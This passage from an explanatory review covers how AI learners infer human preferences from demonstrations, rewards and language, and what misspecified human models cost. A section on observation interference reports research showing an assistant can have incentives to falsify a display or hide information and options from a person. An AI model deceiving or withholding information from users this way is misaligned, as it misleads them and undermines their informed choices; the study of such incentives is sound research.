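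A follow-up experiment varied how reliably the robot expected the person to act, a setting much like β in the Boltzmann model. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfection is also hard to teach, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect path and the person can't show the robot which one they have. The robot lost the least reward when it expected an intermediate amount of noise. The right β for a person with a fixed policy is the one that matches their behaviour, but when the person is teaching, β also determines how much a demonstration can express, so a designer may have a reason to choose it for that purpose.

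People can also decide how reliably to act. Hadfield-Menell considers someone who tells a robot which action they prefer in each situation. Careful answers take more effort than careless ones, but they teach the robot what the person wants more quickly. They also leave the robot fewer mistakes to correct, so there is less room for improvement in the long run.

### Planning for a person who responds

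Larger games need an algorithm, and the standard ones for POMDPs don't apply directly. They can treat a person with a fixed policy as part of the environment, but the choices of a person who plans ahead depend on what the robot will do later. Someone who wants soup may prepare tomatoes if the robot would infer soup from that, and something else if it wouldn't. The planner therefore can't predict the person's behaviour without knowing the robot's plan, but it needs that prediction to evaluate the plan.

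The imaginary coordinator described earlier avoids this problem by choosing a complete rule for the person at every step, at the price of an enormous number of rules. Malik and colleagues found a cheaper solution. Planners usually work backwards from the last round, in a method called value iteration. By the time the planner considers a robot plan σ, it has already calculated what every continuation of that plan is worth, in each state and for each preference. The person knows their own preference, so the planner can look up what each of their actions would be worth to them:

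Q(s, a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(s′, σ after a_H).

The sum runs over the next states s′, a_R is the robot's action under the plan, and V is the stored value of whatever the plan does after the person's action. To keep the formula short, s includes the preference θ as well as the visible state. A rational person picks the action with the highest Q, so the planner assumes that action and ignores the others:

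V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ · max Q(s, a_H).

This is a modified version of the Bellman update, the standard formula for calculating the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The planner now evaluates |A_R| actions at each step instead of |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds an optimal policy for the robot. If the person has three possible actions and could have any of six recipes in mind, the update reduces the number of actions evaluated at each step by a factor of 3⁶, or 729.

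They timed both versions on a cooking task with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard version failed to finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified update also helped methods that only approximate the best plan. Given an hour and five ingredients, one such method found a plan worth nothing with the standard update, but with the modified update it found the best plan for as many as seven ingredients.

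The planner can allow for a person who isn't perfectly rational by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by any rule that depends on Q. The Boltzmann model is one such rule. Here it describes a strategic policy because the person's choices, though still noisy, are based on values that take the robot's reactions into account.

Even so, the task remains a kind of POMDP and, as Fisac and colleagues point out, is still intractable in general.

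### Waiting as a signal

The solutions to the cooking task include a signal that no literal model would predict. The person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot doesn't know which. In each round, each of them prepares one portion of an ingredient or does nothing. They earn a reward only if they complete the recipe the person wants.

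Suppose the robot starts with meat. A literal person who wants soup picks any of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich picks meat or bread. If the person picks bread, the robot's belief in soup falls from 1/2 only to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5, so it may well prepare the wrong thing next. In the best pair of policies that Malik and colleagues computed, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. When the person does nothing, the robot infers that they want a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

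Suppose a person and a learner are making either soup or a sandwich, and together they can prepare four portions in two rounds. The soup needs all four but the sandwich needs only three, so a person who wants a sandwich can signal this by doing nothing for one turn. Doing nothing makes sense only if the learner is watching. Across tasks with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the best pair always completed the right recipe, whereas a literal person and a literal learner failed up to half the time.

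In the paperclip example, the person changed their behaviour while the robot kept its rule. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the person's behaviour stays the same and only the robot's interpretation differs. A person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad, which needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal learner doesn't realise from this that the person wants soup, and the meal fails. A pedagogic learner infers that anyone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps with the soup.

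Their solution combines this kind of teaching with the Boltzmann model. If b is the robot's current belief about the person's preferences, the person's policy is

π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where Q is the best result the team can expect after the two actions. The robot multiplies its belief in each θ by this probability and rescales. But Q depends on what the robot will believe next, which depends on π, which depends on Q again. The planner therefore has to solve for a fixed point at every step as it works backwards from the end. The model assumes that the person sees the robot's action before choosing their own and can tell what the robot believes, with any misjudgements counted as noise.

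With four possible recipes, the pairs completed the right one at the following rates.

| Person's reliability | Literal person and literal learner | Pedagogic person and pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps a very erratic person, presumably because the noise obscures their signals. But a moderately reliable teacher (β = 2.5) does about as well as a literal person who never errs. These comparisons change both the person and the learner, so they can't show how much each contributes. Malik and colleagues later mixed the pairs to find out, and also ran a small pilot with real people. The next two sections cover the results.

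### What one action can reveal

In the last row of the table, even a perfectly rational literal person fails 29% of the time. Rationality doesn't help when two recipes call for the same first step, because a literal cook may take that step whichever recipe they want. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026) offers a proof that learning from a person who acts in isolation always has such a limit, however rational the person is. According to the thesis, a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching can overcome this limit, because a single action can then identify the goal completely.

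This is a Princeton undergraduate thesis, so its proofs warrant more caution than those of a peer-reviewed paper. The one-step result also holds only for games with a suitable structure, presumably like those in Lazarski's paper with Fernández Fisac, where every goal has its own revealing action and signalling carries no penalty.

To signal an exact goal, the person needs at least as many distinguishable actions as there are possible goals. A cook with four possible moves can easily signal which of two recipes they want. The person in the paperclip example has only three actions, so they can't signal one of infinitely many values of θ. But they can tell the robot which of its own three options to choose, and that is nearly all the robot needs to know.

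### Rewards as messages

A reward function written by an engineer is also a signal. Engineers choose it for its effect on the robot, usually after testing it in a few environments. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell describes in his dissertation, is a way to interpret the reward function based on how it was chosen. The robot looks for the true preferences that would have made the written reward a good choice in those environments, and stays uncertain about anything the tests could not have revealed.

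Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a robot and tests it on maps with dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. Any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the test maps, so the score the engineer wrote is no evidence that lava is harmless. A robot that takes the reward literally might drive straight across. With inverse reward design, the robot considers that lava could be terrible. If it then plans for the worst of the rewards it considers plausible, it goes around. It needs this cautious planning because the inference only makes it uncertain about lava.

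In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robot's inference became harder because the labels are not a linear function of the raw sensor readings.

The same inference can make an engineer's work easier. Hadfield-Menell reports a study in which 30 people tuned a reward for five maps, once for all five together and once for each map separately. In the separate version, the robot treated each reward as reliable only for its own map and combined the five. People finished faster this way and rated the task much easier, at 5.49 on average compared with 2.35 on a seven-point scale. The robot also lost less reward on 100 new maps. A study of 60 people who tuned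 a robot arm had similar results. Participants in both studies were trying to reproduce a path that the researchers showed them, so neither study tested how well people can express their own wishes.

### Instructions and descriptions

Everyday language relies on similar inferences. If Alice says that she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because otherwise she would have said so. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) starts from a theory called Rational Speech Acts, which explains this inference with the same kind of climb as in the lawn example. Suppose Alice is equally likely to have eaten all the cookies or only some of them. The literal meaning of "some" fits both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose Alice chooses each word in proportion to how strongly it would make a literal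 listener believe the truth. If she ate them all, she says "all" two times out of three. If she didn't, she says "some". A listener who expects this and hears "some" gives a probability of only (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4 that she ate them all.

The speakers in Sumers and colleagues' own model care about what the listener does, not only about what it believes. A guide who knows which mushrooms are good advises a tourist who has to pick one from a patch of three, and who may go on to other patches alone. The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). If H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, the guide values an utterance at

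(1/H) · (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward in other patches).

If H is 1, an instruction is best because it can direct the learner to the best mushroom. But an instruction is useless wherever that mushroom doesn't grow, so descriptions become the better choice as H rises. In one example, if the trip is long enough, the guide describes green mushrooms even though the current patch has none.

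A pedagogic listener treats the utterance as a designed reward and works backwards to the values that would have made those words the guide's best choice. If the guide is thinking only of the current patch, an instruction shows that one mushroom beats its two neighbours, but little else. The listener can learn more from the same instruction if the guide is also thinking of later patches. The listener usually doesn't know H, the length of trip the guide has in mind, but it can infer H and the rewards together because the form of the advice is a clue. An instruction suggests a short trip, and a description suggests a longer one.

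To test the model, the researchers had 99 people each advise 28 tourists, whose trips covered one, two or four patches. All but three participants used both kinds of advice. As the model predicts, participants favoured instructions for one-patch trips and descriptions for longer ones. From a single piece of advice, a literal listener would earn 0.79 per mushroom in other patches. The listener that inferred H would earn 0.94, slightly more than one that knew the true H. Two listeners that assumed the same H for everybody would earn 0.83 and 0.91. Perfect choices would earn 1.75.

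Participants often chose a true description when a false one would have earned more, which the model failed to predict. It assumes that a guide cares only about the tourist's reward, and such a guide should exaggerate if that leads to better choices, for instance by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a listener could draw stronger conclusions if its model of the speaker included this preference for truth.

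A learner that assumes too much about its teacher can do worse than one that assumes nothing. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated guides who were thinking only of the patch of mushrooms in front of them, and listeners that assumed the guides were planning for a longer trip. These listeners drew general lessons from advice about three mushrooms, and earned less than a listener that took the words literally. A listener that inferred the guide's planning horizon (H) along with the rewards avoided this loss, but drew more cautious conclusions.

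## What a wrong assumption costs

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach a learner risks building either a literal learner that infers too little from a teacher or a pedagogic learner that infers too much from a literal person, as in the lawn example. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic learner with a literal person never does better than a literal learner with a teacher, but the proof supports a narrower conclusion than "build literal learners".

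### The ranking and its proof

Write H₀ for the literal person and H₁ for the pedagogic person, R₀ for the literal learner and R₁ for the pedagogic learner, and U(H, R) for the payoff that a person and a learner earn together. Milli and Dragan's full result is

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality replaces one party, keeps the other and relies on one assumption.

| Inequality | Who changes | Assumption |
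|---|---|---|
| U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) | the learner | R₁ is a best response to H₁, so no other learner earns more with H₁ |
| U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) | the person | H₁ earns at least as much with R₀ as H₀ does |
| U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁) | the learner | R₀ is a best response to H₀, so no other learner earns more with H₀ |

The argument also requires the two parties to share a payoff, which can be reward or the accuracy of the learner's guess, but the person doesn't have to teach as well as possible. The same proof works for a person and learner at any level and their counterparts one level above.

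It requires much more of the learner. R₁ has to be a best response to real teachers, but a designer can only build a best response to a model of them. If real teachers differ from the model, the first inequality can fail, and a literal learner may then do better even with people who are trying to teach. The next section covers the evidence from human data.

### Worst case and average

The middle inequality compares two people facing the same learner, but a designer can choose only the learner. R₀ is the better choice when people are literal, and R₁ is better when they are pedagogic.

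Under the ranking, both learners do worst with literal people, and with them R₀'s payoff, U(H₀, R₀), is at least as high as R₁'s, U(H₀, R₁). A designer who wants the best guaranteed payoff should therefore choose R₀, the literal learner. This guarantee covers only the two kinds of people in the theorem, and either learner could do worse with someone who behaves in a third way.

To compare averages, suppose that a share p of people are pedagogic, the rest are literal, and the learner can't tell them apart. R₁ then earns p·U(H₁, R₁) + (1 − p)·U(H₀, R₁) on average, and R₀ earns p·U(H₁, R₀) + (1 − p)·U(H₀, R₀). Rearranging shows that the pedagogic learner is better when

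p · [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) · [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)].

The first bracket, a, is what a literal learner misses with a teacher, and the second, b, is what a pedagogic learner loses with a literal person. The two learners break even when p = b / (a + b). Given the ranking, neither a nor b is negative, but either could be larger, so the break-even share could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Payoffs for the lawn

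Assigning payoffs to the lawn example shows how much the answer can change. The figures below are illustrative calculations based on the behaviour described earlier, not results from Milli and Dragan's paper. The prior probability that grass is allowed is again 1/2.

First, suppose only the learner's belief matters. Its loss is the squared difference between the probability it gives to "grass is allowed" and the truth, which is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if not. A pedagogic learner paired with a pedagogic person always reaches the right answer, so its loss is 0. In the other three pairings, the learner makes an error only when the person takes the pavement.

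- A literal learner with a pedagogic person sees the pavement only when grass is forbidden. Its belief of 1/3 then costs (1/3)² = 1/9, and this happens half the time, so the average loss is 1/18.
- A literal learner with a literal person has the same loss when grass is forbidden. In another quarter of cases grass is allowed but the person takes the pavement anyway, which costs (2/3)² = 4/9. The average loss is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.
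- A pedagogic learner with a literal person is right except in that quarter of cases, when it is certain of something false and loses 1. The average loss is 1/4.

The literal learner loses 1/18 when the person is teaching, and the pedagogic learner loses 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 when the person is literal. The expected losses are equal when the share of people who teach is (1/12) / (1/18 + 1/12) = 0.6, so the designer should assume pedagogy only if more than 60% of people teach.

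Now suppose the learner must decide whether to cross the lawn itself. It gains 3 by crossing allowed grass, loses 1 by crossing forbidden grass and gets nothing if it stays off. The literal learner crosses if it saw the person walk on the grass. As in the earlier short-cut example, it also crosses if the person kept to the pavement, because the gain is more than twice the loss. It therefore always crosses and earns (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average, whichever kind of person it watches. The pedagogic learner crosses only if the person did. With a pedagogic person, it crosses exactly when the grass is allowed and earns 1.5 on average. With a literal person, it misses half of its opportunities and earns 0.75.

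| Person and learner | Average squared error | Average payoff from crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pedagogic learner | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic person, literal learner | 1/18 | 1 |
| Literal person, literal learner | 1/6 | 1 |
| Literal person, pedagogic learner | 1/4 | 0.75 |

Both columns follow the ranking. But the literal learner's mistake now carries a penalty of 0.5 and the pedagogic learner's only 0.25, so the break-even share of people who teach falls to 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1/3. If half of all people teach, the designer should build a literal learner to minimise squared error and a pedagogic one to cross the lawn.

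The break-even share also depends on the stakes. If crossing allowed grass gains g and the loss on forbidden grass stays at 1, the share is 1 − 2/g for any g above 2. It rises from 0.5 at g = 4 to 0.8 at g = 10, because a pedagogic learner that wrongly stays off the grass gives up more. When g is below 2, both learners stay off after seeing the person on the pavement, so the choice between them makes no difference. It also makes no difference if the learner only has to name the more likely rule, since both would say "forbidden". A designer can therefore save some effort by first checking whether the two assumptions would lead to different actions.

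### Simulated cooks

Malik and colleagues tested matched and mismatched pairs in their cooking task, which has three ingredients and four possible recipes. They trained four robots, each for a different model of the person, and had each one cook with four kinds of simulated person. Each entry in the table is the proportion of attempts that produced the right recipe. The "noisy" people follow the Boltzmann model.

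| Actual person | Learner expects pedagogic, rational | Pedagogic, noisy | Literal, rational | Literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

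Average success ranged from 41% to 94% depending on how the person behaved, but only from 66% to 77% depending on the learner's model of the person. Three of the four learners did almost equally well overall. The fourth, which expected a literal, noisy person, did best with such people but succeeded only 75% of the time with teachers, perhaps because it mistook deliberate signals, such as waiting for a turn, for errors.

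Most entries in the table include a spread, such as 0.743 ± 0.46, which appears to show how much single attempts vary, not the margin of error for the average. A single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.743 has a standard deviation of √(0.743 × 0.257), or about 0.44, and the other spreads also roughly fit this formula. The precision of an average also depends on the number of attempts, which the table doesn't give.

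One comparison seems to contradict the theorem. A rational literal person succeeded more often with the learner built for a rational teacher (0.743) than with the learner built for a rational literal person (0.698). If the latter learner were an exact best response, this could happen only by chance. A gap that small would exceed two standard errors only with about 800 attempts per entry. Replacing the rational literal person with a rational teacher raised that learner's success from 0.698 to 1, a gap that about ten attempts per entry would be enough to establish. Given the spreads, the results still support a large effect of teaching, provided that Malik and colleagues ran more than a handful of attempts, but they don't allow a ranking of the three best learners.

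For noisy people, the four relevant entries (0.969, 0.752, 0.484 and 0.409) do follow the ranking. The break-even rule then gives a share of 0.075 / (0.217 + 0.075), or about 26%. On these figures, a designer should expect teaching even if only a third of people teach, although the estimate is rough for the same reason.

In a follow-up, Malik and colleagues tried ten human policies, half of them biased toward waiting, and again found that pairs did much better when the person taught. A designer can't choose what people are like but may be able to influence it. Milli and Dragan suggest working on robots that are easier to teach, and speculate that simpler robots may be better for this reason.

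### Small errors in the model

The learner's model mattered little in the kitchen partly because all four models described people who pursue their recipe fairly sensibly. It can matter much more when people have a systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that had the correct model of a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann model. How well the learner did depended much more on whether it used the right model than on which bias the person had. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice another one. The Boltzmann learner treats this as evidence that the reward they passed up isn't much better.

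No model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model lets the AI infer nearly correct preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives one discouraging answer and one encouraging one, both for a learner that picks the reward under which the observed behaviour is most probable.

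When actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they value low numbers or high ones. The learner assumes that they follow the Boltzmann model. They do, except that if θ is below 0.001 they hugely overrate one narrow band of numbers. If that band is around 0.9 and the learner sees such a person pick 0.9, it concludes that they like high numbers when they actually want low ones. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, so the person's behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the model.

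Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to sit at exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Their encouraging answer excludes such cases by requiring that the model and the real policy are "strongly log-concave" in θ. Roughly, this means that as θ rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Under this condition,

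average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, in the situations the person actually encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to θ. Halving D halves the bound, so work on better models of people pays off.

However, the bound can be too loose to show that a model is good enough. Hong and colleagues calculate how large D can get if the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.90 and a true one of 0.89, their formula allows D to be as large as 7.3. If the model simply guessed uniformly among the four actions, D would never exceed ln 4, about 1.4. The result therefore gives designers a reason to improve their models, but little idea of how far off the inferred reward might be.

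The experiments were more reassuring. Hong and colleagues gave simulated people in small grid worlds two biases: overconfidence about where their moves would take them, and too strong a taste for immediate reward. In a spacecraft landing game, they simulated people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person. They also trained a program to imitate 10 real players of the landing game, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, its estimate of the landing site steadily improved. But they had the imitation to aim for, whereas a designer who refines a model by guesswork might correct one error and introduce another.

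Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure the error. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a great deal without changing how the person ranks policies, while reversing the sign of a reward function with tiny values barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when their rankings are exactly reversed.

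By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward when the person's behaviour differs slightly from the model. Suppose someone values option A above option B by just 0.01. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that they choose A 50.25% of the time. If they preferred B by the same amount, they would choose A 49.75% of the time, so a shift of half a percentage point in their behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

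Someone who chooses almost at random may still lose a lot if the learner gets them wrong. They would lose little if they were nearly indifferent, but the learner can't distinguish a small gap in value from a low β, so they may instead care a lot and make many mistakes.

More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate show that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be nearly unrelated to the true one. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.90, the later penalty is equivalent to 900 now, so the two cancel out and don't affect behaviour. A learner that assumes 0.90 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function includes them. But with a factor of 0.89, the penalty is equivalent to only 890, so each visit brings a net reward of 10. Larger rewards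 and penalties could make this net reward arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world.

These theorems show that learners lack guarantees, but not that they usually fail. Few people have preferences like those in the café example, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner might avoid the problem by considering a smaller set of reward functions. That set must still contain the true reward function, so the learner would be making an assumption about what people can want instead of how they behave.

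An error in β, by contrast, is harmless in their analysis because it only rescales the inferred reward, without changing the ranking of policies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. But Skalse and Abate assume the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action. The earlier warning about setting β too high still applies when the learner has only one or two observations, because the wrong β can then make it far too confident. The scale also matters when the learner must weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as a penalty for asking a question.

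More generally, Skalse and Abate show that a learner based on the Boltzmann model tolerates errors only if the person acts as the model predicts someone with slightly different preferences would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* assumes that people act this way, and finds that the inferred reward then works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. A teacher may not act this way. The pedagogic person on the lawn always walks on allowed grass, which the Boltzmann model predicts only for someone who much prefers grass to pavement. A learner that considered this preference possible would wrongly attribute it to the teacher.

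### Errors that more data won't fix

A wrong model does the most lasting damage when it treats a bias as noise. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual model of ratings does this by attributing every departure from a person's real preferences to uniform randomness. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 60% of raters pick the longer one out of habit. The learner infers a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the longer answer, and more votes make it more confident in that gap. The paper proposes changing β, the rater's assumed rationality, for individual comparisons so that the learner gives less weight to votes that are probably biased.

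*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) examines feedback that is misleading in only some contexts. It compares two hypothetical worlds whose true rewards differ only in those contexts. The feedback is so similar in both that a learner with a limited number of questions can't reliably tell which world it is in. The difficulty depends on how common the misleading contexts are, how strong the bias is and how far apart the two worlds' rewards are. A learner that is told where the misleading contexts are can overcome the difficulty by directing its questions there.

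Another approach is to cap the total amount by which feedback departs from the ideal during training. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves an upper bound on the learner's losses under this cap, and a lower bound that no algorithm can beat. Both bounds grow in the same way as the cap rises, so some of the loss comes from the feedback itself and a better algorithm can't remove it.

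Mistakes about which options a person had can be especially harmful. If a shopper can't properly assess a cheaper product and buys the one in flashy packaging, a robot that doesn't account for this will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case described in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the person's feedback is the worst possible for their true preferences among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite preferences. Some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer who can't avoid error can lean towards the safer kind. Milli and Dragan make the same kind of argument for the literal learner.

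All these results assume that the learner gets the person's policy wrong but doesn't change it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the earlier research it cites on modelling people's errors assumes a policy that stays fixed over time. If people adapt to the learner, an error in its model of them that was small when measured in advance may not stay small.

### When an assistant hides information

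An assistant often controls what a person sees as well as interpreting what they do, so its model of the person can affect whether it shows them the truth. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have a reason to hide information from them (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, 2024). They count an action as interference if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on immediate reward.

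In one example, a person has to run a job on one of two computers. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether AMD or Intel makes the processor. The assistant doesn't know either preference. Today both computers are CPU-based and differ only in the processor's make, but later the assistant will have to choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for the person.

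If the person picks the computer they like better, the assistant learns which make they prefer but nothing about their preference for GPUs. It can learn more by falsifying the display so that one of the computers appears to have a GPU. The person's choice then shows their preference for GPUs, which matters later, but they may end up with the wrong make today.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the right type is worth 10 later and the right make is worth 1 today. An assistant that doesn't know which type the person prefers has to guess, and is right half the time.

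| What the person does | What the assistant shows | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the computer they like better | the truth | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Picks the computer they like better | a false choice of GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Uses a code: first computer for "GPU", second for "CPU" | the truth | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Picks the computer they like better and states their preferred type | the truth | 1 | 10 | 11 |

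The assistant has an incentive to mislead because the person acts on immediate outcomes. If the person instead follows their half of an optimal pair of policies, as in the third row, the assistant gains nothing by falsifying the display. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. But they find the code implausible, because the person would have to agree on it with the assistant beforehand and ignore their own preference about the computers in front of them.

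If a designer expects a person to use this code but the person has never heard of it, the designer makes the same mistake as the pedagogic learner. The assistant interprets a preference for AMD as a request for a GPU, and the pair earns 6, the same as if the assistant had guessed.

Letting the person talk to the assistant works better. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send each other messages freely, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference and lets the person choose naturally. In the table, asking the person is worthwhile if it lowers their payoff by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues point out that people would tire of answering a question before every decision, and that the two sides may misunderstand each other.

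An assistant with private information may have a reason to hide things even from a person who plays optimally. Suppose someone is choosing a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with their system. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions. The person sees fewer versions, but if they know the assistant's rule, they learn more from the shorter list than they would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the person takes the assistant's whole policy into account, some optimal pair of policies never leaves them less informed than they could have been. This guarantee doesn't apply to people who take what they see at face value.

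The Boltzmann model gives the assistant a different reason to hide information. For example, a person may have to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show them a full manual that lists the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0, and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that they earn 3.93 on average. With the manual, it predicts more mistakes when the better setting is worth only 1, and the average falls to 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual.

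A perfectly rational person would earn 4 either way. The summary is better only if people make more mistakes when less is at stake, as the Boltzmann model predicts. An assistant that assumed this about someone who reads manuals carefully would withhold the exact values for no benefit, and the person might have needed them for something else.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. The person sees one attribute of each product, and the assistant sees another attribute of some of them and can remove products from view. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for them. When the person chose more reliably, hiding products still conveyed what the assistant knew but wasted what the person knew, so the assistant did best by hiding fewer. An assistant that underestimates how reliable people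 are would therefore hide more products from them than it should.

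## Finding out how people communicate

The losses described in the last section depend on how many people teach and how closely their teaching matches the learner's model of it. Researchers can measure both in experiments if they assign the participants' preferences.

### Doing a task and showing it

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues asked one group of people to do a task and another group to show it to someone else. The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals and had usable data from 59 people recruited online. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

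Suppose one goal is up and to the right of the start, and another is in the bottom right-hand corner. Someone heading for the upper goal can go right first or up first, but going right first looks for a few steps like a trip to the lower goal. On trials where one route revealed the goal sooner than another, the "show" group took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 in the "do" group. The "show" group did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

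People also taught in a way the researchers' model had not predicted. For the goal in the corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but the "show" group swerved on an average of 0.83 of 3 trials and the "do" group on only 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal a direct approach to the goal.

Participants in the "show" group were told to show their partner where the reward was, so the experiment establishes that people know how to teach, but not that they would teach without being asked.

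The second experiment gave people more to teach and a reason to teach it. Of 60 participants, 58 supplied usable data. Participants crossed a grid to a yellow square worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, which makes 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants first practised on all eight. The researchers then told them which colours were safe in each round and paid the "do" group for their own points. They told the "show" group that another person would watch their moves and apply the lesson on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well as their own.

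| Average behaviour | "Do" group | "Show" group |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The "do" group took efficient routes. The "show" group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on them even when white tiles were available, and sometimes went back and forth where two safe colours met. Going back and forth makes sense as a message to a literal observer, who counts each extra step on orange as evidence that orange is safe.

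Teaching took these participants extra time but didn't detectably lower their scores, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. A designer therefore can't learn from this experiment how much reward people would give up to teach, which is the central trade-off in an assistance game. The pupil was also another person, and people may teach a machine differently.

### What the audience learns

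To find out whether the teaching helped, Ho and colleagues gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which is a literal learner because it does not account for teaching. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the "show" group's demonstrations, as expected from the ranking theorem in the last section.

Human observers benefited too. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the 464 demonstrations from the second experiment to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe. The researchers told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. They assigned this message independently of whether it was true, so some observers of "do" demonstrations believed they were watching a teacher.

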